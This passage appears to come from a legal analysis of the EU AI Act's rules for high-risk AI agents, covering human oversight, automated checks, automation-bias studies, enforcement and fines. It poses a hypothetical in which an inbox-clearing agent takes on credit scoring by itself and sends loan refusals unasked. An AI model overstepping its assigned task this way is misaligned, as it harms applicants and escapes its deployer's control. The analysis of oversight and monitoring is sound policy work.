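This seems to conflict with the rule that foreseeable misuse lies outside the intended purpose, which the draft repeats, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). The two are consistent if credit scoring is part of the agent's intended purpose unless it is clearly and consistently excluded, in which case it is misuse.

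Vendors of general-purpose agents therefore have a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses. According to Nannini and colleagues, they can either restrict the agent's purpose, both by contract and technically, or design for the strictest rules that could foreseeably apply. Few vendors will want to meet the requirements for credit scoring, hiring and border control when their agent is used mostly to manage email.

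If the vendor has validly excluded credit scoring, the lender becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(c), even if it doesn't change the software. CERRE gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose system and uses it, with a prompt template, to filter CVs. The company becomes the provider because of the new purpose, not because of any technical change.

The lender then has to carry out a conformity assessment for an agent it didn't build, and the vendor's exclusion releases the vendor from the duty to help. The lender can't avoid this by setting the agent to ask an officer before every refusal, because human involvement doesn't change a system's high-risk status. That setting would help with Article 14, but the lender would still have to show that the agent meets the other requirements, including those on data and accuracy. In most cases, the lender would have to stop using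 the agent this way.

Contract terms don't change who has which role under the Act. Digitalisierung & Recht reports that xAI's Grok Bot has been able to make phone calls for users in the United States since 4 November 2026, and that its terms make the user the "caller of record" and solely responsible. In the EU, a clause like that might determine which company compensates the other. It wouldn't by itself make a user the provider of a high-risk system, or release a vendor that was the provider from its obligations.

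Individual employees can also use a general-purpose agent in a high-risk area. In one of CERRE's examples, a company gives all its staff an AI assistant. HR staff still rank job candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some have it compare candidates' skills and degrees. CERRE finds it unclear whether this makes the company a provider, and worries that a low threshold would turn a great many deployers into providers.

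A summary that leaves the recruiter to compare candidates seems too remote from the hiring decision to count as evaluating them, which is a listed use. A systematic comparison by the assistant is closer. Knowledge also matters. If a company finds its recruiters sorting candidates with the assistant and lets them continue, it has in effect accepted the new purpose.

### When nobody assigned the high-risk task

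The Act fits least well when an agent takes on a high-risk task without being asked. Suppose the small lender tells its office agent to clear a backlog in the loans inbox. Nobody tells the agent to assess creditworthiness, but it does so when it compares the incomes and debts in the emails and sends refusals to applicants it judges unpromising.

CERRE raises this kind of case but does not resolve it. It considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, because the rule depends on a person or company having modified the intended purpose. It asks for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the vendor and the organisation in whose environment the agent acts. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues found that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

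There are arguments for holding either company responsible. The vendor built an agent that chooses its own steps toward a goal, and if it advertised this ability without stating any limits, it would probably count as the provider of a high-risk system under the Commission's draft. The lender chose the goal, gave the agent access to the loans inbox and allowed it to send emails. But if the vendor clearly excluded credit decisions and the lender only wanted its inbox sorted, neither intended what happened.

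The most reasonable solution is to judge the lender by what it does once it finds out that the agent is scoring credit. The first batch of refusals is an accident, but if the lender knowingly leaves the agent running, it has adopted credit scoring as a purpose and should become the provider. However, this rule rewards a lender for not checking what its agent does. Article 26 doesn't require deployers to monitor systems that aren't high-risk, and a deployer has few occasions to notice what an agent is doing if it never asks for approval.

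An authority could argue that a lender that connects an autonomous agent to its loans inbox should know what will follow. That argument is fair, but it stretches the word "modify" in Article 25(1)(c). Until there is guidance, preventing the problem is easier than deciding who is responsible for it. If the lender had required approval for every email to an applicant, it would have discovered the problem at the first refusal. Nannini and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the access it needs, so an agent that sorts an inbox should be able to read messages but not send them. In any case, rejected applicants would still have their rights under data-protection law.

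### Whether automated checks can replace a human overseer

If the bank's loan officers can't review every refusal the agent proposes, the bank might buy a second AI system to check each one and release those that pass. This would breach Article 26(1), even if the second system made fewer mistakes than the officers, because the instructions for use require a loan officer to review and release refusals.

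A vendor that writes its own instructions has more freedom to decide how its system is overseen, but it can't make software the overseer. Article 14(1) requires that natural persons can oversee the system, and Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to natural persons. The Commission's draft also classifies linked AI systems as one, so a credit agent and an automated reviewer would form a single system that still needs a human overseer.

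Automated checks can still determine when a person gets involved. Kaptein and colleagues think the checking software should request human approval selectively and give the reviewer the relevant context. Baum and colleagues also see rules set in advance as complementing human intervention and determining when it happens. A vendor could count such checks among its built-in oversight measures, provided people have real control over the rest.

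But officers see only what the software shows them. Suppose it flags 1,000 of the 10,000 refusals, including 300 of the 400 wrongful ones. The officers correct those 300 and never learn of the other 100. They can't use their power to override the agent "in any particular situation" if they don't know about the situation. A random check of 5% of the unflagged refusals would find about 5 of the 100 errors. That is enough to show that the software is missing cases, but most of the 100 applicants would still go without a loan.

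A vendor that relies on automated checks should therefore make sure people can inspect a random sample of what the software let through, tighten its thresholds and stop the agent. It also needs to know how many errors get past the checks, which uncalibrated scores like Kyvvu's can't show. It should also decide what happens when the checking software fails. Kaptein and colleagues recommend that the agent stop by default in that case if the organisation has a legal duty to control it.

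Nannini and colleagues distinguish permission from authority. Software can enforce permission by blocking actions that nobody allows. Authority means that the right person uses informed judgment before an important action takes effect. If the bank adds automated checks on top of its officers' full review, it strengthens permission without changing the officers' authority. If it uses the same checks to release refusals that an officer would otherwise have read, its position is the same as with the script that releases every case, although the checks are more selective.

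## What experiments and usage data show about reduced human review

When the bank reviews fewer refusals, the harm to applicants depends on how many wrongful refusals its officers would have caught. A vendor can use evidence of this to show that its oversight measures are "commensurate" with the risks and that people can oversee the agent "effectively", as Article 14 requires. An authority can use it to judge whether a change affects the agent's compliance, or whether the bank gives its officers enough support. But whatever the evidence shows about how well the required review works, the bank must still follow the vendor's instructions.

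Researchers studied how people supervise automated systems long before the AI Act. In 2024, Sterz and colleagues summed up the results as mixed. In some studies people caught a system's errors, and in others they relied on it too much or overrode correct output. More recent experiments use tasks closer to the bank's, and a few look at time pressure or long sessions.

### Lenders and recruiters advised by a biased AI

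The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the experiment closest to the bank's situation, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had taken part in an earlier exercise, and a lender's pay depended on how much one of their chosen borrowers had repaid.

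About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received them from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both AIs about equally. They slightly favoured women without AI, showed no such preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women and Italians with the generic AI. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. A large number of reversals therefore can't prove that the bank's review works, because officers can disagree with an AI often and still pass on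 its bias.

In follow-up interviews, participants put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. It recommends monitoring outcomes continuously and giving decision-makers data on their performance.

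*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found that people tended to follow biased AI recommendations when choosing job candidates. The study's 528 participants read a job description and five résumés, then picked three candidates to interview. The candidates were equally qualified, but simulated AI recommendations favoured White or non-White candidates to different degrees. Participants chose both groups at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. With a biased AI, they favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time. They followed a moderately biased AI whichever group it favoured, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

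Participants had four minutes per job, or at most 48 seconds per résumé, slightly less than the 54 seconds the bank's officers have under change A. Wilson and colleagues didn't vary the time, so their experiment doesn't show whether three minutes would have helped. It might not have, because no single recommendation was clearly wrong. The bias showed only across many choices, so an officer who reads one refusal at a time could miss it at any speed. Someone at the bank also has to compare results between groups of applicants.

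Neither experiment compares full review with partial review. They show that a person's involvement doesn't guarantee a fair decision, but not that the bank can safely do without that person.

### Less time, longer sessions and rarer errors

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in front of them. They set a time limit for half the images in each round.

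The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. But in about 7% of cases, experts who had been right on their own switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's estimate. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger, because the experts gave the AI's estimate more weight, but it did not make these switches more common.

This is only modest evidence against change A. Time pressure in this experiment mainly affected how far off a percentage was, which has no exact counterpart at the bank, where an officer either releases a refusal or doesn't. Rosbach and colleagues also note that earlier studies have produced conflicting results on whether people under time pressure rely on automation more or less.

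Faster review can even be better review if reviewers have suitable tools. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) covers court decisions against people who have not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers with an AI assistant checked the legal requirements 24% to 34% faster and made fewer errors. A bank could cite this result if it shortens reviews by redesigning the case file, but not if it simply tells officers to hurry.

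Long sessions seem to be a separate problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a test of people supervising Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asked users to approve its actions. The participants were 1,053 paid professional testers working in a test environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command.

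Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Testers rejected about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome of the comparison. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, which may have made them careless. Still, the decline is relevant to the bank. An officer finishes the fiftieth file after two and a half hours at three minutes per file, or after 45 minutes at 54 seconds per file.

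Errors are also harder to spot when they are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment in which people labelling images missed fewer targets as targets became more common. In one part of the experiment, where 10% of the images contained a target, the average person missed more than half of the targets. Combining several people's answers usually helped, but here it made the misses worse because most people were making the same mistake. A second loan officer might therefore add less than the bank expects, although reading a loan file is slower than labelling an image.

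Reviewers may not notice that they are missing errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the output, but failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks even though their success in finding defects varied widely. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested a new interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

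### How often people approve what an agent proposes

Usage data cover far more people than these experiments, but most of those people write software. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests. That doesn't prove they were careless, since most requests were probably harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that people think harder about one substantial decision than about a long series of small ones. They may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

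Many users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, while people with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. By that summer, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, which can change or delete files.

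Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be a sensible way to oversee a coding agent, because a developer can watch the work and often undo it. It suits the bank less well, because an officer can't step in on a refusal they aren't looking at.

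These figures are for a product that asked for approval unless the user changed the settings. Auto mode became the default for many new Claude Code sessions on 14 August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Later figures will therefore be weaker evidence of what users choose for themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

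Human reviewers of code written by AI agents also become less thorough with time. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), they approved more of the agents' work as they gained experience and wrote 28% fewer comments on it. They may have learned that the agents deserved more trust, faced pressure from a backlog, or slipped into a habit of approving. The paper favours habit because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, but it can't rule out justified trust.

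There is much less information on high-risk uses. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic examined on its public API, and finance for no more than a few percent. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the actions, but Claude made these classifications and couldn't see whether customers reviewed the results later. For hiring, Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 figure from the company Resume Builder that 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

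Developers and loan officers also have different incentives. A developer who approves a bad command may lose a day's work, whereas a loan officer who approves a wrongful refusal may never hear of it again. Rates of careless approval in coding could therefore underestimate the rates in lending. They could also overestimate them, because reviewing refusals is a loan officer's job, while reviewing commands interrupts a developer's work.

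*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (Constantino, 2022) argues that the proposed Article 14 paid little attention to overseers' responsibilities and might fail in police departments and other "street-level bureaucracies", public services whose frontline staff deal directly with people. Constantino argues that this could harm fundamental rights. The enacted Article 26(2) answers part of the criticism by requiring overseers to have competence, authority and support. Constantino's argument draws on known difficulties in these services and includes no measurements, so it doesn't show how often police officers correct an AI system or what happens when a department cuts its reviews.

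### How many wrongful refusals each kind of review catches

The earlier calculations for the bank assumed that officers catch every wrongful refusal they see. Given these experiments, that looks far too optimistic. Suppose instead that officers catch half of the errors in the files they review, and that 400 of the 10,000 proposed refusals (4%) are wrong.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing large volumes of AI output, gives a simple formula for the errors that get through:

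undetected errors = V × p × (1 − d)

Here V is the number of outputs, p is the share that are wrong, and d is the probability that review detects an error. With full review, d is 0.5, so 10,000 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 200 wrongful refusals go out and officers catch the other 200. If officers review a random sample of 1 in 20 outputs, each wrongful refusal has a 5% chance of being reviewed and, if reviewed, a 50% chance of being detected, so d is 0.025. Officers then catch 10 errors and 390 go out.

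The table adds two of the bank's other options. Under change A, officers have 54 seconds per file and are assumed to catch only one error in five. The targeted review again covers all 3,000 refusals near the cut-off score, which contain 360 of the 400 errors, plus a random 5% of the rest.

| Review | Refusals reviewed per month | Wrongful refusals caught | Wrongful refusals that go out | Officers' time |
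|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every refusal, three minutes each | 10,000 | 200 | 200 | 500 hours |
| Every refusal, 54 seconds each | 10,000 | 80 | 320 | 150 hours |
| Targeted review | 3,350 | about 181 | about 219 | about 168 hours |
| Random 1 in 20 | 500 | 10 | 390 | 25 hours |

Compared with full review, reviewing a random sample saves the bank 475 hours a month but lets through 190 more wrongful refusals, or one for every two and a half hours saved. Targeted review saves about two-thirds of the officers' time and lets through only 19 more wrongful refusals than full review.

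The targeted result depends on the vendor knowing where the agent makes its mistakes. If the mistakes were spread evenly over all 10,000 refusals, reviewing 3,350 refusals would catch only about 67 mistakes.

### What a random sample can still do

Reviewing a random sample corrects few individual decisions, but it can show the bank that the agent is getting worse. With 4% of refusals wrong, officers find about 10 errors a month among 500 files. If the share rises to 8%, they find about 20. If the share were still 4%, they would find 20 or more in fewer than 1 month in 200, so the bank should investigate.

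By the time the warning comes, 780 wrongful refusals have gone out in the month when the error rate doubled. The officers would also miss a small change. If the rate rises only from 4% to 5%, they can expect to find 12 or 13 errors instead of 10, which looks like ordinary variation.

Samples are weakest at detecting discrimination against a small group. Suppose applicants of one ethnic origin account for 5% of refusals, and about 25 of their files are in the monthly sample. If 12% of those refusals are wrong, three times the average, the sample contains three errors and the officers catch one or two. At the average rate, they would catch one or none. Even if the bank may lawfully record applicants' ethnic origin, it would need many months of data or a larger sample from that group to tell the difference.

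A bank might also want to use a sample to show that review is unnecessary. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends a sample of about 3/q cases with no errors, where q is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. If the true error rate is q, the chance that n random cases contain no error is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n is about 3/q.

The bank would need about 300 refusal files in which its officers find no errors to show that fewer than 1% of its refusals are wrong. If the officers miss half of all errors, it would need about 600. An ordinary month's sample has 10 known errors, so the bank is far from meeting that standard.

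The same paper reports a test in which AI systems, not people, reviewed drafts. When the researchers said that 3% of the drafts contained errors but 30% actually did, 29 of 40 reviews included no fact-checking. When they gave the true figure, every review included some fact-checking. If people react similarly, a vendor that exaggerates its agent's accuracy in the instructions for use also weakens the review that the instructions require.

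### Testing oversight with checklists and planted errors

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of methods, from checklists to experiments. A checklist might ask whether overseers have had suitable training, whether they know about automation bias, and whether the system has a stop button. Completing one takes little effort, but the bank would get the same result before and after change A, because none of the answers depends on how long an officer spends on a file.

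Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that an authority can see that a deployer has assigned and trained somebody, but that this is a poor guide to whether that person could overrule the system when it matters. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, cites a 2023 trial in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, which a training certificate would not have revealed.

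In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record how many errors they detect and whether they override the outputs they should. Langer and colleagues warn that such experiments take money and expertise, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat the tests. They suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment where a checklist gives no clear answer. A 70% cut in review time would be a good reason for the bank to run an experiment.

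Day-to-day records are a cheaper source of evidence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking the time reviewers spend on each case, their approvals per hour and how often they override the system. It also proposes a maximum workload per reviewer, above which the organisation would have to slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

These records can help spot a change, but they can't show how many errors get through. If officers make 200 correct reversals a month, the agent may have made 400 errors and they caught half, or it may have made 200 and they caught them all. The bank can tell which is true only if it knows what share of errors its officers catch, which is why *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends planting known errors among the cases that reviewers receive.

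The bank could add 50 invented applicants to the officers' normal queue, each with a plainly wrong refusal. If officers catch 25, they probably catch about half of similar real errors. The Spanish supervision agency would keep planted errors out of live use, but errors about invented applicants can do little harm if the software deletes the cases afterwards.

Tests with planted errors can overstate how well officers catch the agent's real mistakes. Planted errors may be easier to recognise because somebody designed them to be wrong. Officers may also become more alert, as the people labelling images did, if the test has a higher error rate than their normal work. A test with 20 wrongful refusals among 200 files has an error rate of 10%, compared with 4% in the bank's ordinary queue.

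Wrong refusals can also be hard to identify. It is clearly an error if the agent misreads an applicant's income, but nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. Langer and colleagues also point out that fairness has several definitions that can't all be satisfied at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests first establishing the right answers for past cases, with enough time and resources, then checking how many of the errors reviewers catch under their normal workload. For example, two senior officers could spend half an hour on each of 200 old files before their colleagues review the same files at the usual speed.

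Articles 14 and 26 set no pass mark for such a test. Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant. Until there is a standard, a comparison is more convincing than a single score. If officers catch half of the errors when they have three minutes and a fifth when they have 54 seconds, an authority can tell, without knowing the legal minimum, that the bank has made its oversight worse.

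### What follows if the review catches little

Suppose a test shows that the officers catch only 1 in 10 wrongful refusals, even when they spend three minutes on each file. Ending the review would then save 500 hours a month but lose 40 corrections. The bank could argue that such a weak safeguard is hardly worth keeping and that removing it barely affects the agent's compliance.

An authority could instead conclude that oversight is hardly effective if officers catch only a tenth of the errors, and that the vendor should improve the review or rely on other measures. This reading fits the Act better. Under the bank's argument, a deployer would become freer to drop a safeguard as the safeguard got worse, and could weaken it itself by overloading its staff.

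The bank still has some grounds to make its argument to the vendor, which decides what oversight the agent needs. Officers who spend time on a review that finds almost nothing have less time for a better one. Better checks can also make a large difference. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of US food benefits in 27 jurisdictions. With the success rate of an ordinary check raised from 50% to 80%, every jurisdiction could bring its payment errors below the target, including when it reviewed only the highest-risk cases. But the simulation assumes the higher success rate and doesn't show how to achieve it.

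Fewer reviews could therefore catch more errors if officers used the time well. If the bank spent its full 500 hours on the 3,350 files in the targeted review, officers would have about nine minutes for each. They would see 362 of the 400 wrongful refusals. If the extra time raised their detection rate from 50% to 60%, they would catch about 217, compared with 200 when they reviewed everything. Targeted review would catch more than full review if officers detected more than about 55% of the wrongful refusals they saw.

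To reduce reviews lawfully, the bank can run the test, send the results to the vendor and ask for a targeted setting that the vendor has assessed. The results would give the vendor evidence for allowing fewer reviews, as long as the bank uses the time saved to review the remaining files more carefully.

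## How, and from when, loosened oversight could be sanctioned

No authority or court has yet decided a case under the high-risk rules, because the duties don't start until December 2027 at the earliest. The Act's penalties chapter has applied since August 2025, but deployers of high-risk systems can't breach Article 26 until their duties start.

### Agents that were already on the market

Many systems will remain exempt even after that date, because the amended Article 111(2) applies the rules to systems already on the market only once their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers deployers, so while an older agent remains exempt, the bank has no duties under Article 26 and the vendor has none under Article 16.

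According to recital 39 of the Omnibus, this grace period covers a whole "type and model", so it doesn't matter when the bank buys its own copy. If the vendor lawfully sold one copy of its agent in November 2027, it can still sell the unchanged agent in 2029, and a bank that buys it that year has no duties under the high-risk rules.

Every agent that a bank uses today will have been on the market before the deadline of 2 December 2027. If the bank stops reviewing refusals now and still isn't reviewing them in 2028, no authority can fine it under Article 26 as long as the agent's design stays the same. The first cases will therefore concern agents that vendors first sell, or significantly redesign, after the deadline. Vendors update agents often, so many older ones may lose the grace period quickly.

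The bank could also end the grace period itself if loosening oversight is a significant change in design. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, paraphrases the condition as "substantially modified". Recital 177 of the Act supports this, since it treats the two concepts as equivalent in substance. But Article 111(2) mentions only changes in design, so a new purpose or a new staffing plan should not be enough:

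- **Change A** (54 seconds per file) leaves the design alone.
- **Change B** (1 refusal in 20) probably does too, because the vendor designed the setting that the bank uses.
- **Change C** (removing the approval step) alters the design. The bank would come under the Act and probably become the provider at the same moment.
- **Change D** (no human review) depends on the method, as it does for substantial modification.

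With an older agent, the bank could therefore have a clerk release every refusal unread without breaching Article 26, though data-protection law would still apply.

Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same. A city that uses an older system to decide benefit claims could reduce human review until then without breaching Article 26, but not afterwards.

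### Who would bring the case

National market surveillance authorities enforce the deployer's duties. For the bank, that authority will normally be the national financial supervisor, because Article 74(6) gives it that role for high-risk systems that financial institutions use in direct connection with their financial services.

The AI Office has exclusive competence to supervise an AI system when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose AI model it is built on. This covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. For example, if an AI developer used its own agent to screen job applicants, the AI Office would supervise it as both provider and deployer.

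If the bank's vendor built the credit agent on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise the vendor and the financial supervisor would supervise the bank. A dispute over change B could involve both, with the financial supervisor examining whether the bank followed the vendor's instructions and the AI Office examining whether the vendor should have offered the setting. The financial supervisor can ask the AI Office to look into the vendor, but the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

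If the bank became the provider by removing the approval step, the AI Office would probably have no role in supervising the modified agent, because the model and the system would then have different providers. The Act also leaves systems provided by financial institutions to national supervisors.

The AI Office has some powers that Article 99 doesn't give national authorities. It can impose daily penalty payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover, and it must publish its decisions on non-compliance. Its procedural rules were still a draft in November, according to *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks. The institute broadly supports the draft but wants more protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

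### What a case would look like

Suppose the vendor first sells its agent in January 2028 and the bank adopts change D that June. A case might proceed as follows:

1. **Someone reports the change.** Applicants can't see that the reviews have stopped, so the likeliest source is a loan officer. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act.
2. **The supervisor asks for documents.** It would want the instructions for use, the agent's logs and the officers' work schedules.
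3. **It evaluates the agent.** Article 79 requires this where an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The supervisor must also inform the public bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality body.
4. **It orders a correction.** If the agent doesn't comply, the supervisor must require corrective action within 15 working days at most. The bank could bring back the reviews or stop using the agent. If it did neither, the supervisor could restrict or recall the agent, and a recall can mean disabling it.
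5. **It considers a fine.** The bank could challenge the decision in a national court, which might ask the Court of Justice what the disputed words in the Act mean.

Article 79 is better suited to faulty products than to poor staffing, because it refers to whether "the AI system" complies, and under change A the agent itself works as before. But the authority must evaluate compliance with all the Act's obligations, including the deployer's, so the bank would struggle to argue that its staffing is outside the evaluation.

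Where the vendor's instructions are lax, an authority could use Article 82, which allows it to act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to people's fundamental rights. If the instructions permitted the bank to review only 1 refusal in 20, and many of the unreviewed refusals were discriminatory, the authority could require the vendor or the bank to take measures. The bank might then have to change its practice even though it had followed the vendor's instructions.

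### The fines for deployers and providers

Osborne Clarke's text of Article 99 gives the same ceiling for breaches of the deployer's duties as for breaches of the provider's:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Deployer's duties under Article 26 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Provider's duties under Article 16 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Duties to help a new provider under Article 25(2) and (4) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
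| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover |

The higher of the two figures applies to large companies, so a bank with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies and the slightly larger "small mid-caps", so a small lender with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000 for a breach of Article 26. Member states decide how far authorities can fine public bodies, so a city might face no fine.

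Becoming a provider therefore doesn't raise the maximum fine. The main burden is the extra duties. A bank that becomes the provider without noticing will breach many of them at once, and Article 99 doesn't specify whether a single maximum applies to the total fines for several breaches.

The Omnibus added the duties in Article 25(2) and (4) to the list, so a vendor that refuses to give the bank the documentation it needs for a new assessment now risks a fine. Article 27 is still not on the list. A bank that fails to update its fundamental rights impact assessment may face a penalty anyway, but the amount depends on national law.

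When an authority sets a fine, it must consider all relevant circumstances, including how long the breach lasted, how many people it affected, whether it was intentional and how much the company gained from it (Article 99(7)). Change D would count against the bank on each of these. The bank could argue for a lower fine if it had reported the problem itself and reopened the affected applications. The authority must also consider whether another authority has fined the bank for the same conduct, for example a data-protection authority for unlawful automated decisions.

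High maximum fines may still not deter the bank if it expects nobody to notice. Change B saves 475 hours a month, or about €228,000 a year if an officer's hour costs €40. If the bank puts the chance of a €10 million fine at 1% a year, its expected annual cost is €100,000, less than half of what it saves.

### What the records can prove

The approval log may prove little, even though it is the obvious evidence. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) names two requirements a record must meet before anyone can use it to answer a yes-or-no question about particular events. The record must link the events to the relevant legal category, and it must contain the relation on which the answer depends, such as who had authority over a decision when the agent made it.

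One of Janssen's questions is whether a human was able to intervene, which depends on whether somebody had the authority to override the system and enough time to do so. A bare log records that an action took place, when it did and whether the system permitted it. Janssen concludes that such a log can't answer the question, even if it is tamper-proof.

Suppose the bank's log contains the entry "refusal released, officer 12, 10:42". A reader can't tell from this whether officer 12 had the right to reverse the refusal, or whether the agent would have sent it at 10:43 anyway. To settle that, the record also needs to include when the officer opened the file, what access rights the officer had that day, and whether a case waits until somebody acts.

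Janssen claims only that this information is necessary. A record that contains it may still be false or incomplete. Janssen has planned an experiment in which three panels of experts would try to answer such questions from different kinds of records, but has no results yet. The argument is also close to a truism, since nobody can read from a record what it doesn't contain. An authority can fill some of the gaps by combining the log with other documents and interviews. But if nobody recorded the officers' access rights or the opening times, it may be unable to reconstruct them a year later.

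Each kind of record helps with a different question:

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Log with opening and release times | How long each file was open | Whether the officer read it |
| Work schedules | How many hours of review were possible | How officers divided their time between files |
| Setting history | Who reduced the share of reviewed cases, and when | Whether the vendor had assessed that setting |
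| Software change history | When the bank removed the approval step | Whether other reviews replaced it |
| Reversals by officers | Whether disagreement with the agent fell | How many errors officers missed |

Work schedules may be the best evidence against change A. If they show only 150 hours of review time in a month with 10,000 refusals, officers can't have averaged more than 54 seconds per file. An authority can work this out even if the log doesn't record when officers opened each file.

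Janssen's criterion doesn't cover questions about patterns, such as whether the agent discriminates. To answer these, an authority needs results for many applicants. Under Article 77, an equality body can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority. If the documentation isn't enough to establish whether there was an infringement, the equality body can ask that authority to organise technical tests of the agent.

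Evidence can also be lost before a fine is imposed. Deployers must keep logs for at least six months, but the AI Office can impose a fine up to five years after a continuing breach ends, and national authorities will have their own time limits. A bank that wants to be able to defend its reviews should keep its logs and setting history for longer than the minimum.

### What rejected applicants can do

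Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has breached the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The complainant doesn't have to be an applicant, so a consumer group could complain. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision or any money.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer takes a decision based on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer has to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. To explain a refusal honestly under change D, the bank would have to disclose that the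 agent refused the loan without an officer's review. Under change A, the bank could truthfully write that an officer had reviewed the file, and the applicant would not find out about the 54 seconds.

The right in Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so borrowers will often rely on the Consumer Credit Directive instead. Article 86 formally took effect in August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so applicants probably can't use it before then. They also can't use it against a bank whose older agent is still in the grace period.

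Consumer organisations can also bring collective actions, because Article 110 adds the Act to the EU directive on representative actions. Such actions suit loosened oversight because a single applicant rarely knows that the bank has cut its reviews and may have lost too little to sue. A consumer organisation could act for all 9,500 people whose refusals nobody read.

### Whether a modifier is liable as the manufacturer

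The AI Act contains no right to compensation. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make compensation claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in February 2025, as Bauer notes. Claimants are left with the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) and national law. Member states must transpose the directive by 9 December 2026, almost a year before the high-risk duties start.

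The directive makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products and expressly covers software, including AI. Under Article 8(2), someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then makes it available on the market, counts as a manufacturer. The directive also covers modifiers who put a product into service, but defines this as the first use of a product that nobody has placed on the market. A deployer that modifies a system only for its own use may therefore escape this liability, unless a court treats the modified system as a new product.

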